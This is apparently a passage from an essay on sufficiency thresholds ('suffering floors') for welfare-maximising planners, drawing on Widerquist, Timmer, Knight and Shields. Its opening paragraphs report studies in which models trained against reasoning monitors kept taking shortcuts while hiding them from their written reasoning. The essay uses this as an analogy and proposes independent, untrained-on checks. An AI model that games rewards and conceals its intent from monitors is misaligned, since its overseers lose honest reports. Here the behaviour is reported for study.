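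Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives further evidence that the model hadn't simply become more honest. Features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions during the run. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising "bad thoughts" leaves most misbehaviour in place and leads models to hide their intent.

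This is only an analogy for a suffering floor. The model left out facts about its own conduct, whereas a planner that hid suffering would distort a patient's reports. Google's run was also small, was not part of any production model, and had no floor or budget. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a planner under pressure to reduce complaints would reduce complaints more than pain.

Google avoids training models against the monitors that read their reasoning, according to the safety report as Zvi quotes it in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A hospital could similarly use daily pain scores to enforce the floor, but have independent staff interview a random sample of patients and keep those interviews out of the planner's training. If 5 per cent of patients were hiding severe pain and would admit it in an interview, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one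 of them. The disadvantage is that the planner can't learn from the best evidence, so people have to correct its mistakes.

### When the minimum becomes a maximum

A floor can also harm the people above it. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that a strict minimum could absorb so many resources that nobody rises above it. He criticises the view that no number of trivial benefits to people who have enough can outweigh a significant benefit to someone who doesn't. He assumes that society can give every healthy person enough income, that it can never fully prevent the illnesses and accidents that push people below the threshold, and that spending more on prevention always helps somebody.

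Lowering the speed limit by one mile an hour, for example, slightly inconveniences drivers and prevents a few serious injuries, so the view requires it. The same reasoning applies to each further reduction until the roads are completely safe, cars have disappeared, or slower traffic harms the economy so much that it pushes more people below the threshold than it saves.

Suppose a million people are at +6, and accidents put 1,000 of them below a floor of −4 in each period. Each time the planner takes 1 unit of welfare from everyone else to improve safety, the number of accidents halves. No option prevents every breach, so the planner falls back on minimising breaches before it considers anything else. After ten rounds, about one person per period still falls below the floor, and everyone else is at −4. The floor is so low that this outcome, which the planner ranks best, gives almost everyone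 a life of constant suffering.

A momentary floor is more exposed to this objection than a lifetime floor because it counts every bad period separately. A person who spends one period at −8 after an accident and nine at +6 has a total of 46. She has no further claim under a lifetime floor at 0, but a momentary floor requires the planner to prevent the accident. In Hoy and colleagues' income data, far more people were poor in at least one year than over the whole period. A lifetime floor is still open to the objection, because a child with a painful incurable disease may never reach a total of 0, and attempts to help her could absorb any budget.

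Sufficientarians could try to exclude health and safety from the minimum. Widerquist answers that sufficiency concerns how well people's lives go, so it would be arbitrary to help those who have too little because of poverty but not those who have too little because of illness. Roger Crisp gives absolute priority only to non-trivial benefits. Knight objects that making a benefit very slightly larger could then take it from having almost no weight to outweighing any gain above the threshold.

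A more promising reply uses two thresholds. In *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, Timmer (2022) proposes that benefits below the lower threshold should have absolute priority only over benefits above the higher one. Other comparisons depend on the size of the benefits and the number of people. With thresholds at −4 and +6, the planner could refuse to lower a million people from +6 to keep a few from falling below −4. It would still have to protect those few if doing so only took away benefits above +6.

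Widerquist objected that, on such views, the higher threshold might become the new maximum. That is much less troubling at +6 than at −4, but it means the lower threshold is no longer a strict floor. Such views also have a consistency problem, because enough benefits above +6 can outweigh getting someone to +6, and enough people reaching +6 can outweigh getting someone to −4, yet no benefits above +6 can outweigh getting someone to −4. Magnus Vinding's view of pain has the same structure and the same difficulty.

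Liam Shields gives up absolute priority. In *Reply to Critics* (2017), he describes the threshold as a point where our reasons to benefit someone change. Knight's example of an airport terminal supports some flexibility of this kind. A new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings, but a few workers would probably be seriously injured building it. Knight thinks building it is permissible, and most people seem to accept such projects.

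Large weights can also require too great a sacrifice. Timmer reports that Knight considers a view on which each unit up to a threshold of 100 counts 101 times as much as a unit above it. Two people at 100 then score 20,200, while one at 200 and one at 99 score 20,199, so on this view one person should lose 100 units for the other to gain 1. Knight recommends smaller weights, but these also protect people below the threshold less.

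Limiting the floor to suffering that the planner's own actions cause would not fully answer Widerquist's argument either, because a planner that builds roads helps to cause accidents.
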